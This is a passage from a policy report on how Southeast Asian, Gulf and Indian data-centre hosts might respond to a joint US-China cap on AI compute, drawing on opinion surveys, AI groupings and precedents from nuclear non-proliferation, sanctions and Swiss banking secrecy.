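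Singapore accounts for about half of the net swing to China in 2026 among the ten countries included in both years' averages. Joanne Lin, who coordinates the survey, suggests in Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* that the regional result could reflect discomfort with America's unpredictability on trade and transactional approach to partners, and doubts about its commitment to international rules. In Singapore, 76.8 per cent of respondents named American leadership as a concern, compared with 51.9 per cent across the region, according to Seasia's *Singapore Tops Regional Leadership Rankings as Trump Leads Southeast Asia Worries*.

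Other answers suggest that Singaporeans were turning away from the United States more than they were warming to China. The share who expected relations with China to improve fell slightly, from 45.8 to 43.0 per cent. The share who trusted the United States most to uphold international law fell from 20.2 to 11.8 per cent. But the share who trusted China most to do so rose from 12.0 to 21.5 per cent, so the change was not purely a protest against Trump.

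Across the region, confidence in the United States as a security partner fell only slightly, from 44.9 to 42.7 per cent. Many respondents may therefore want American protection while doubting American trade policy. If a government shares these mixed views, its attitude to a cap might depend on whether it sees the cap mainly as a security or a commercial matter.

### Preferences that did not predict conduct

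Predictions based on the survey would have been wrong about how both the Malaysian and Singaporean governments treated chips. At least two-thirds of Malaysian respondents have chosen China every year since 2024, but their government introduced export permits for American chips and told data centres to follow American rules. Singapore's respondents moved sharply towards China in early 2026, but by that November their prime minister was working on a way for American officials to carry out checks in Singapore.

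The ministers faced a much narrower question than the survey respondents did. They had to decide what to do about chips that only American companies could supply in quantity, while the respondents were considering how ASEAN as a whole should align. A Singaporean might think that ASEAN should lean towards China, its largest neighbour, but that Singapore should stay close to the United States.

Lin and colleagues also asked how ASEAN should respond to the rivalry. Only 4.1 per cent of Malaysian respondents (about eight people) and 1.6 per cent of Singaporean respondents (about four) said it had to pick a side. The most popular answer in both countries was to strengthen ASEAN's own unity, followed by continuing not to take sides. Answers to the forced-choice question therefore show what respondents would want if hedging failed, an outcome host governments work hard to avoid.

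These preferences would matter most if China signed a cap and then asked a host for undeclared capacity. Officials who already leaned towards Beijing might be more willing to consider the request, especially if they thought Washington unreliable. If both powers wanted the cap enforced, a host would not have to choose between them. No known survey covers that case. Pollsters could usefully ask respondents whether their country should admit inspectors if the United States and China both requested it, and whether their answer would change if their country had no vote on the rules.

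The support for ASEAN unity is mildly encouraging for hosts that might bargain together, but there is little sign that respondents see India as a natural partner. When the survey asked which outside partner ASEAN should turn to as a hedge against the rivalry, only 5.7 per cent of Malaysians and 6.1 per cent of Singaporeans chose India. Most preferred the European Union or Japan. A bloc that included India would therefore have to start from a shared interest in data centres.

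### The Gulf and India

The ISEAS survey covers only ASEAN countries, so its results cannot be used to judge opinion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia or India. Polls of the general public in those countries more often ask whether people have a favourable view of the United States and of China. The answers are hard to compare with a forced choice, because someone can like both countries or neither. People in the Gulf monarchies may also be reluctant to criticise their government's foreign policy to a stranger. In the UAE, only about a tenth of the population are citizens, so a representative sample of residents would consist mostly of foreigners.

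Alsudairi and Ghiselli's research on Saudi commentators is closer to a study of elite opinion. But it concerns a bargaining tactic, the threat of turning to Beijing, and does not show which power Saudi officials would choose if the tactic stopped working.

### Two rival groupings

Joining a formal initiative is a firmer statement than answering a survey, because a government has to put its name to it. Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, requires little of its members. Ng (2025), in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, describes its founding declaration as non-binding, with a section on building trusted networks and data centres. According to *India Joins Pax Silica* (India's World), it also seeks to ensure that "aligned nations can develop and deploy transformative technologies at scale". A strict compute cap would prevent some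 of that development.

China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists Malaysia among the signatories but none of the other four hosts. Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Brunei, signed at the end of July, according to 第一财经's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By 3 November, WAICO had 38 founding members, according to a Chinese official cited in IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026).

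| | Malaysia | Singapore | UAE | Saudi Arabia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Not a member | Joined December 2025 | Joined January 2026 | Not a member; first talks held | Joined February 2026 |
| WAICO (as of July 2026) | Founding member | Not a member | Not a member | Not a member | Not a member |
| Own arrangement with the United States | Trade agreement (October 2025), which its trade minister later called void | Talks on access to chips and on enforcement (November 2026) | AI cooperation agreement (May 2025) | AI deal | AI partnership (February 2026) |

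None of the five hosts had joined both groupings by July, but a country can join both. Kazakhstan appears on Starr's lists for each, and Indonesia's economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica. The hosts that joined only one therefore chose to do so, though they may not have given up much by making that choice.

Malaysia chose WAICO after making its own trade agreement with Washington. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (2026) says most South-East Asian governments pursued such agreements instead of Pax Silica. Starr reports that Malaysia is one of only four WAICO members, along with China, Brazil and Russia, in the top 30 of a British index of national AI capacity.

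China has offered 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in several regions, and wider access to an AI weather-warning system. These could help Malaysia's officials and companies, but they are no substitute for advanced chips. That may be why membership did not stop Malaysia from telling data centres to obey American rules four months later.

Saudi Arabia has kept out of both groupings. Gulf News' *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains* reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, held a first round of talks with Riyadh in January but did not say whether the United States would invite it to join. Saudi Arabia also hosts the headquarters of the Digital Cooperation Organization, a 16-member body founded in Riyadh in 2020, which gives it a forum of its own for discussing technology with smaller states.

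Joining Pax Silica has not guaranteed good treatment, since the United States lists Singapore, a founding signatory, among countries with a higher risk of diversion.

The governments are also more willing to join groupings than respondents to the ISEAS survey would like. In 2026, only 16.3 per cent of Singaporean and 14.9 per cent of Malaysian respondents agreed that ASEAN members should be free to join any informal grouping that suited their national interests, down from about a quarter in each country the year before. The most common answer in Singapore was that members should be wary of groupings that could weaken ASEAN. Singapore had signed the Pax Silica declaration less than a month before the survey began.

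### Statements about limits on AI

Three host countries have signed a declaration that MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. In all, 35 countries signed the declaration, which concerns the opportunities of AI, at a Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that all of Pax Silica's members signed, which would include Singapore, the UAE and India. The UAE's delegation included G42, Core42 and MGX, three companies that would lose business if a cap slowed data-centre construction.

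India had already taken a similar position in its AI partnership with the United States. It signed the partnership in February, the same day it joined Pax Silica on the sidelines of its AI summit in New Delhi.

Malaysia has put more emphasis on safety. It belongs to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary framework for cooperation on AI, according to Twentytwo13's *Cooperation with other nations, international bodies allows Malaysia to be involved*. It also plans to host the permanent secretariat of an ASEAN network on AI safety, which MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes as a way to share knowledge, training and research. A government hosting this network would have some staff who understand what a cap is for, but the network has no role in inspecting data centres.

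At the United Nations, the hosts have supported resolutions that commit them to little. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, an American one on safe and trustworthy systems and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their own capacity. Neither is binding, and neither limits training or chips. WAICO's stated purpose is just as broad. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the organisation should help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", a goal that both supporters and opponents of a cap could cite.

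These are positions on regulation in general, and no government has drafted a compute cap for the hosts to accept or reject. The June declaration, the clearest apparent sign of opposition, is weaker evidence than it looks, because Singapore, the UAE and India signed it when the United States was promoting it and opposed strong regulation. They probably signed partly to stay on good terms with the United States, and the same wish would favour a cap if Washington later promoted one with Beijing. The hosts would still compare what each text required of them, and the declaration required no inspectors, no register of chips and no limit on what their data centres could train.

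## Historical cases of smaller states under great-power controls

No two great powers have jointly limited computing power, but the United States and the Soviet Union jointly limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States has also often pressed other countries to enforce its trade and banking controls. Malaysia, the UAE and India have all been involved in these efforts, sometimes as enforcers and sometimes as places where people evaded the controls.

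### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the closest precedent for a joint cap, and draft AI treaties borrow from it. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to admit international inspectors. In return, they could share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Almost every country has since joined.

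In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked because most governments preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied willingly, while the superpowers coerced the few that wanted the bomb regardless. In their account, this coercion was practical only because there were so few such countries. The superpowers also had to act together, since either could otherwise have let its own friends arm while its rival held back.

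Until well into the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were both tempted to let allies have the bomb. In a roundtable on Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Coe explains why that changed. If the United States let an ally have the bomb, the Soviet Union would do the same for one of its own. Neither would gain much advantage over the other, and each would lose influence over a country that no longer needed its protection.

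Only part of Coe and Vaynman's account carries over to computing. If China hid chips in Johor and the United States hid them in Abu Dhabi, the two would end up roughly level and the cap would be worthless to both. But nuclear weapons make a state more independent, whereas a host that secretly rents out chips gets only money and has to keep the arrangement secret. If anything, it would depend more on the power protecting it. So the fear of losing control over allies, which matters a great deal in Coe and Vaynman's account, would do little to stop Washington or Beijing from seeking hidden capacity.

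Coe and Vaynman draw on archives from the treaty's negotiation and on data about how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules. South Africa is a good example of the cooperation they describe. In August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that it had spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, and several governments protested. South Africa called off the test but went on to build six bombs.

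South Korea gave way more fully, dropping a mid-1970s plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, which can be used in bombs. The United States had threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a Korean reactor and had promised to keep its troops in the country, according to *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008). South Korea depended on the United States for technology and defence much as the UAE does now, and it could not turn to the Soviet Union instead.

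Historians disagree about why the superpowers cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Leopoldo Nuti argues in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, Macdonald et al., 2017) that they did so less because of unruly allies than because each could now destroy the other. He thinks Moscow's main worry was a nuclear-armed West Germany. Miller, replying to Coe in the roundtable, finds that American policy changed because China's 1964 nuclear test made officials expect other countries to follow. If Nuti is right, Washington and Beijing might not enforce a cap together until they fear AI about as much as the superpowers feared nuclear war. Their 2026 talks show little sign of such fear.

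Both superpowers also made exceptions to non-proliferation when other interests mattered more. Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974, partly because a nuclear India could help to balance China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help. The American defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that the rivalry made it easier for countries outside the treaty to evade pressure, and that American efforts against proliferation grew much stronger once the Cold War ended. On that view, a cap run by two rivals would be easier to evade than the NPT has been since 1991.

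### What it cost to get signatures

Verdier's model explains why the superpowers needed side deals as well as a treaty. In the model, a country gives up nuclear weapons if

reward for joining + penalty for refusing ≥ advantage over a rival − cost of the weapons.

Countries at peace with their neighbours, such as Mexico and Senegal, needed only the benefits in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to persuade them to join. Those with more to lose, such as South Korea and Taiwan, also needed security guarantees or threats. Neither was enough for a few countries, including India and Pakistan, which the superpowers left out and punished.

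The same reasoning would apply to a cap. Suppose four hosts would each join for benefits worth $1 billion, while India wanted $6 billion. A treaty with equal terms would have to offer all five hosts $6 billion each, or $30 billion in total. Separate deals would cost $10 billion, but each would have to be negotiated. The other four hosts would probably also hear about India's terms and ask for more.

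Smaller countries also influenced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *Into the bargain*, a thesis by the historian Jonathan Hunt, concludes that cooperation between the superpowers was necessary but not sufficient, and that countries without nuclear weapons wrote some of their preferences into the text. Hosts might do the same with a compute cap if the two powers needed their signatures quickly. The NPT's founders could wait for countries such as the UAE, which joined only in 1995, 27 years after the treaty opened, but a cap would be useless if a major host took that long to join.

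### The Khan network in Malaysia and Dubai

A. Q. Khan, an engineer who helped build Pakistan's bomb, ran a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Much of its business went through Dubai, the UAE's trading centre. In 1994 and 1995, B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan based there, allegedly sent Iran two containers of parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges in return for $3 million. The Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* records this and dozens of similar cases.

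Libya ordered 5,000 centrifuges and later raised the number to 10,000, according to a history cited in *Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks* (Salisbury, 2018). Tahir had some of the parts made at SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering firm whose parent company belonged to a son of the prime minister. Malaysian police found that very few people at the factory knew what the parts were for. SCOPE sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai in 2002 and 2003. In October 2003, Western governments seized five containers on their way to Libya.

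The seizure didn't immediately change much in Dubai. Two weeks later, Tahir arranged for more equipment to pass through Dubai to Libya. That same month, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Twenty Five Years of Transshipments Through the United Arab Emirates*, the UAE's customs director refused an American request to stop 66 devices that can trigger nuclear weapons, and the devices went on to Pakistan.

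SCOPE resembles a data-centre operator that doesn't know, or doesn't ask, what its customer is doing. Salisbury finds that networks often chose a country as much for its level of development and their personal connections there as for its weak rules. Malaysia had capable factories and Tahir had family ties there, so a stricter law might not have kept him away. Under a cap, Johor's power supply and location next to Singapore would similarly attract customers.

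But the network was a private business selling to weak states, and neither Washington nor Moscow wanted it to succeed. The case is therefore better evidence about leaks through companies than about a host government that helps a great power cheat.

After the First World War, Germany evaded limits on its military by working in other countries. The Treaty of Versailles banned it from having submarines, tanks or an air force. In 1922, German shipyards opened a design office in The Hague with the German navy's backing. The office kept submarine engineers at work and sold designs to other countries. The German army also trained pilots and tank crews at secret bases in the Soviet Union until 1933. The victors' arms inspectors worked only in Germany, and the Dutch office looked like an ordinary foreign company, as a rented data hall in Johor, Malaysia, would. The Netherlands had not signed the treaty,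 so it broke no promise by hosting the office, whereas a country that had joined a compute cap would break its promise by hosting similar evasion.

### How long reform took

Khan confessed on television in February 2004. That April, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every country to control exports that could help make weapons of mass destruction. The UAE passed its export control law in August 2007, three and a half years after the confession, and Malaysia passed its own in 2010, more than six years after it.

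American pressure seems to have led the UAE to pass its export control law sooner. In early 2007, Washington was considering tighter export limits for a new group of countries with a high risk of diversion. Shulman (2007), the general counsel of the Wisconsin Project, recommended in March that the UAE be among the first members. The UAE passed the law five months later, and the United States never put the country in such a group.

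The UAE had a lot to lose by acting. Dubai's annual trade with Iran had reportedly reached $12 billion, and some 8,000 Iranian businesses operated there, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Export Law Blog's *UAE Responds to U.S. Pressure and Adopts Export Laws* reported at the time that an Iranian newspaper had warned that the UAE "would not be able to repeat its economic boom years".

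The UAE passed its law on strategic goods before it was able to fully enforce it. It had modelled its rules on Singapore's, according to an American embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The committee in charge first met in May 2009, and a cable published by WikiLeaks (2009) shows American experts asking the UAE to speed up. *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (Dunne, 2012) reports that by March 2012 the government had still not formally published a list of controlled goods, which it needed to fully enforce the law. Between 2007 and 2011, one scheme sent more than 105,000 parts to Iran through a company in Dubai.

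Dunne attributes most of the real progress to the UAE's own plans for nuclear power, announced in 2008. Foreign suppliers wanted to be sure their equipment would not end up in a neighbour's weapons programme, so good controls became a condition for nuclear power, which the UAE badly wanted. A guaranteed supply of chips could give host countries a similar incentive under a cap.

Malaysia had less to gain in security from export controls and risked losing trade. The trade ministry's *Strategic Trade Act 2010* traces the country's export control law to the UN resolution, but the resolution was already six years old when parliament approved the law in April 2010. Malaysia's new prime minister, Najib Razak, also wanted closer relations with the United States, and he attended President Obama's nuclear security summit in Washington that same month. The law set a minimum prison sentence of five years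 for offenders, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls*.

Trafficking also shifted between countries when they tightened controls at different times. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that traffickers made noticeably more use of Malaysian ports after Dubai tightened its controls. The shift may have been modest. Salisbury cites a study of 122 Iranian purchasing cases, of which 13 involved the UAE and at most five involved Malaysia. Still, if Malaysia enforced a compute cap two years before India did, some customers would probably use data centres in India during those two years.

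These delays came mostly from writing new laws and setting up offices. Malaysia introduced chip permits much faster in 2025 because the 2010 act already existed. But a cap would need powers that the act lacks, so the longer delays may be a better guide to how long it would take to implement.

Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that governments caught with suspicious nuclear technology comply more readily if they can deny having broken the rules. They can deny it plausibly because the same equipment has peaceful uses. AI chips also have many innocent uses, so inspectors might get an illegal training run stopped sooner by letting the host blame its tenant. But a host that had arranged the run itself could use the same excuse.

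### Re-exports to Russia after 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies banned exports of many electronic parts to Russia. Traders in other countries soon supplied Russia instead. According to Russian customs data, the UAE's exports of electronic parts to Russia rose about sevenfold in 2022, to about $283 million. Microchips made up $24 million of that total, up from $1.6 million. Kazakhstan's exports of advanced chips to Russia rose from about $12,000 to $3.7 million.

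In the first nine months of 2023, Turkey, a NATO member, reported $158 million of exports to Russia and five nearby countries in the categories of goods that Western governments most wanted to keep from Russia. The average for the same months from 2015 to 2021 was $28 million. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's 2023 imports of goods useful on the battlefield were only about 10 per cent below their pre-war level, although Russia paid higher prices for many of them.

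Pressure on banks worked better than appeals to governments. In December 2023, the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Banks in Turkey, the UAE and even China began to delay or refuse payments, and Turkey's total exports to Russia in the first quarter of 2024 were about a third lower than a year earlier. Traders then found smaller banks and middlemen, and trade continued at a lower level.

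This case resembles the present American chip controls more than a joint cap, because China never joined the restrictions and, together with Hong Kong, supplied most of the restricted electronics.

The trade in servers is more worrying for a cap. In 2024, a Mumbai company sent Russia about a thousand Dell servers that had come to India from Malaysia. Both countries are among the five hosts, and neither stopped the servers. Under a cap, each movement would need approval, and Malaysia and India would also have to compare their records. Otherwise, a trader could tell Malaysia that the servers were staying in India and tell India that they had never arrived.

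### India's nuclear exemption and Russian oil

India tested a nuclear device in 1974. *The Nuclear Club*, a book by Hunt, explains that the NPT counts a country as a nuclear power only if it tested a device before 1 January 1967. India could therefore have joined the treaty only by giving up its weapons, and it refused. For most of the three decades after the test, the main nuclear exporters sold it little fuel or equipment.

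In July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to end India's nuclear isolation. India would open its civilian reactors to inspectors, continue its pause on nuclear testing and tighten its export controls. It put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and kept the other eight for military or other unrestricted use. In September 2008, the 45 countries of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear exports, agreed to exempt India from their ban. Several members objected and China was reluctant, but none used its power to block the exemption.

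The United States wanted India as a counterweight to China and hoped to sell it reactors. India had bargaining power partly because it had managed without the treaty for so long that further exclusion was a weak threat. The deal still put Singh's government at risk. Communist parties withdrew their support because they thought the agreement tied India too closely to the United States, and Singh won the resulting confidence vote by only 275 to 256.

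India's exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules weakened the wider system. Pakistan asked for the same terms and did not get them, and China went on to build more reactors for Pakistan despite the rules. If the United States let India train models above a compute cap's limit, China could likewise claim an exception for one of its partners.

In the 1960s and 1970s, American allies used their ability to build nuclear weapons to obtain military aid and defence commitments, and Japan used it in seeking the return of Okinawa, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). The CIA predicted in 1975 that such cases would become more common. Saudi Arabia and other countries later threatened to seek nuclear weapons if the United States did not meet their demands. A country that hosts large data centres could bargain in the same way by hinting that it might stay outside a compute cap.

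India's exemption is an imperfect guide because the United States promoted it alone, when China was much weaker. Under a joint cap, China would have an equal say from the start. India also already had nuclear weapons in 2005, while most of its planned data centres don't yet exist.

More recently, Russia's share of India's crude imports rose from about 2 per cent before the invasion of Ukraine to about 35 per cent two years later. American officials tolerated the purchases at first because the trade kept world oil prices down. In August 2025, Trump imposed an extra 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods to punish the purchases, but India kept buying.

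In October 2025, the United States put sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil. Refiners that dealt with them now risked losing access to Western banks, and India's imports of Russian oil fell by roughly a third between November and December. The earlier US tariff on Indian goods had less effect. It mostly hurt exporters of clothes and jewellery, who had no say in where refiners bought their oil. Under a compute cap, penalising the data-centre operator that broke the rules might therefore influence a host country more than taxing all its exports.

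### Swiss banking secrecy

A host country that sold undeclared computing capacity would have to keep its customers' secrets, as Switzerland did in building its banking industry. From 1934, Swiss law made it a crime for a banker to reveal a client's details. By the early 2000s, Swiss banks held roughly a quarter of the world's offshore wealth, some of it hidden from tax authorities.

In 2007, Bradley Birkenfeld, a former employee of Switzerland's largest bank, UBS, told American investigators how the bank helped rich Americans evade tax. A criminal conviction could have destroyed UBS's large business in the United States. In February 2009, UBS paid $780 million and handed over the names of about 250 clients. That August, the Swiss government agreed to provide details of about 4,450 accounts. In January 2010, a Swiss court found that the agreement had no proper basis in Swiss law, and parliament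 had to approve it before most of the transfers could go ahead.

Wegelin, like other smaller Swiss banks, had thought it was safe from American prosecution. It had no American branches and took in clients who were leaving UBS. American prosecutors charged it in 2012, and it pleaded guilty and closed the next year. About 80 other Swiss banks then confessed to American authorities and paid more than $1.3 billion in total to avoid prosecution.

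Other powers also wanted change. In 2009, the G20 group of large economies, which includes China, threatened to penalise tax havens, and governments later agreed to exchange information about bank accounts automatically. Switzerland sent its first data in 2018, eleven years after Birkenfeld went to the authorities. Some cheating continued, and in 2025 a Credit Suisse company pleaded guilty to helping Americans hide more than $4 billion.

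All five AI hosts now take part in the exchange. Their banks already have to find out where foreign customers pay tax and report those customers' accounts to the host government, which passes the information on. A similar rule for data-centre tenants would be a much smaller change now than it would have been twenty years ago. It would not be enough by itself, because a tenant's name does not show what its chips are doing in the way that a bank's records show how much money a client has.

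The United States never joined the Common Reporting Standard, the international system for exchanging bank account information. It demands information from foreign banks under its own law and gives less in return, and some American states have become popular places to hide money. A host asked to open its data centres to inspectors could reasonably suspect that American companies would get similar exceptions.

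### When hosts complied

| Case | What the host or its companies could lose | Did rival powers agree? | Was domestic law ready? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, mid-1970s | Reactor fuel and American support | Largely | Not a major obstacle | Dropped the purchase |
| UAE and Malaysia after Khan | American trade and goodwill; nuclear supplies for the UAE | Yes, through the UN | No | Laws after 3½ and 6 years; enforcement later |
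| Re-exports to Russia | Little at first; later, access to dollars | No | Only partly | Trade grew, then shrank |
| India's nuclear exemption | Nuclear trade it already lacked | China gave way | Not a major obstacle | India got most of what it wanted |
| India's oil purchases | Tariffs, then access to Western banks | No | Not a major obstacle | Kept buying, then bought less |
| Swiss banks | American business and access to dollars | Largely | No, it required secrecy | Secrecy for most foreign clients ended over about a decade |

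Hosts complied most readily when they or their companies believed they would otherwise lose access to a market they could not replace. The threat had to be credible as well as large. UBS could see that prosecutors had a witness and a case, while Dubai's traders had learned over years that nobody would stop them.

Agreement among the great powers made evasion harder because smaller states had no rival power to turn to, but it did not produce quick enforcement by itself. No permanent member of the Security Council opposed Resolution 1540, yet Malaysia took six years to pass a law implementing it. American pressure got some banks and refiners to comply within months even when Russia and China objected, though many later found ways around it.

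Domestic law largely determined how fast a willing government could act. Malaysia introduced chip permits quickly because it could use an existing act, while Switzerland had to change or override its own secrecy rules. Hosts that passed the necessary laws before a cap took effect could save years. The two powers could make passing these laws a condition for early chip deliveries, as the UAE's suppliers did with nuclear equipment.

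These few cases were chosen because they resemble some part of a compute cap, and a different selection could support the opposite conclusion. For example, in 1996 the United States threatened lawsuits and visa bans against foreign companies that did business in Cuba. Canada and the European Union responded with laws that barred their companies from complying, and Washington suspended the provision for lawsuits until 2019. These cases, like the chip cases, also leave out smuggling that was never discovered. Khan's network had supplied Iran through Dubai for years before the 2003 seizure, and a study written in 2002 might have counted the UAE as a country with few known violations.
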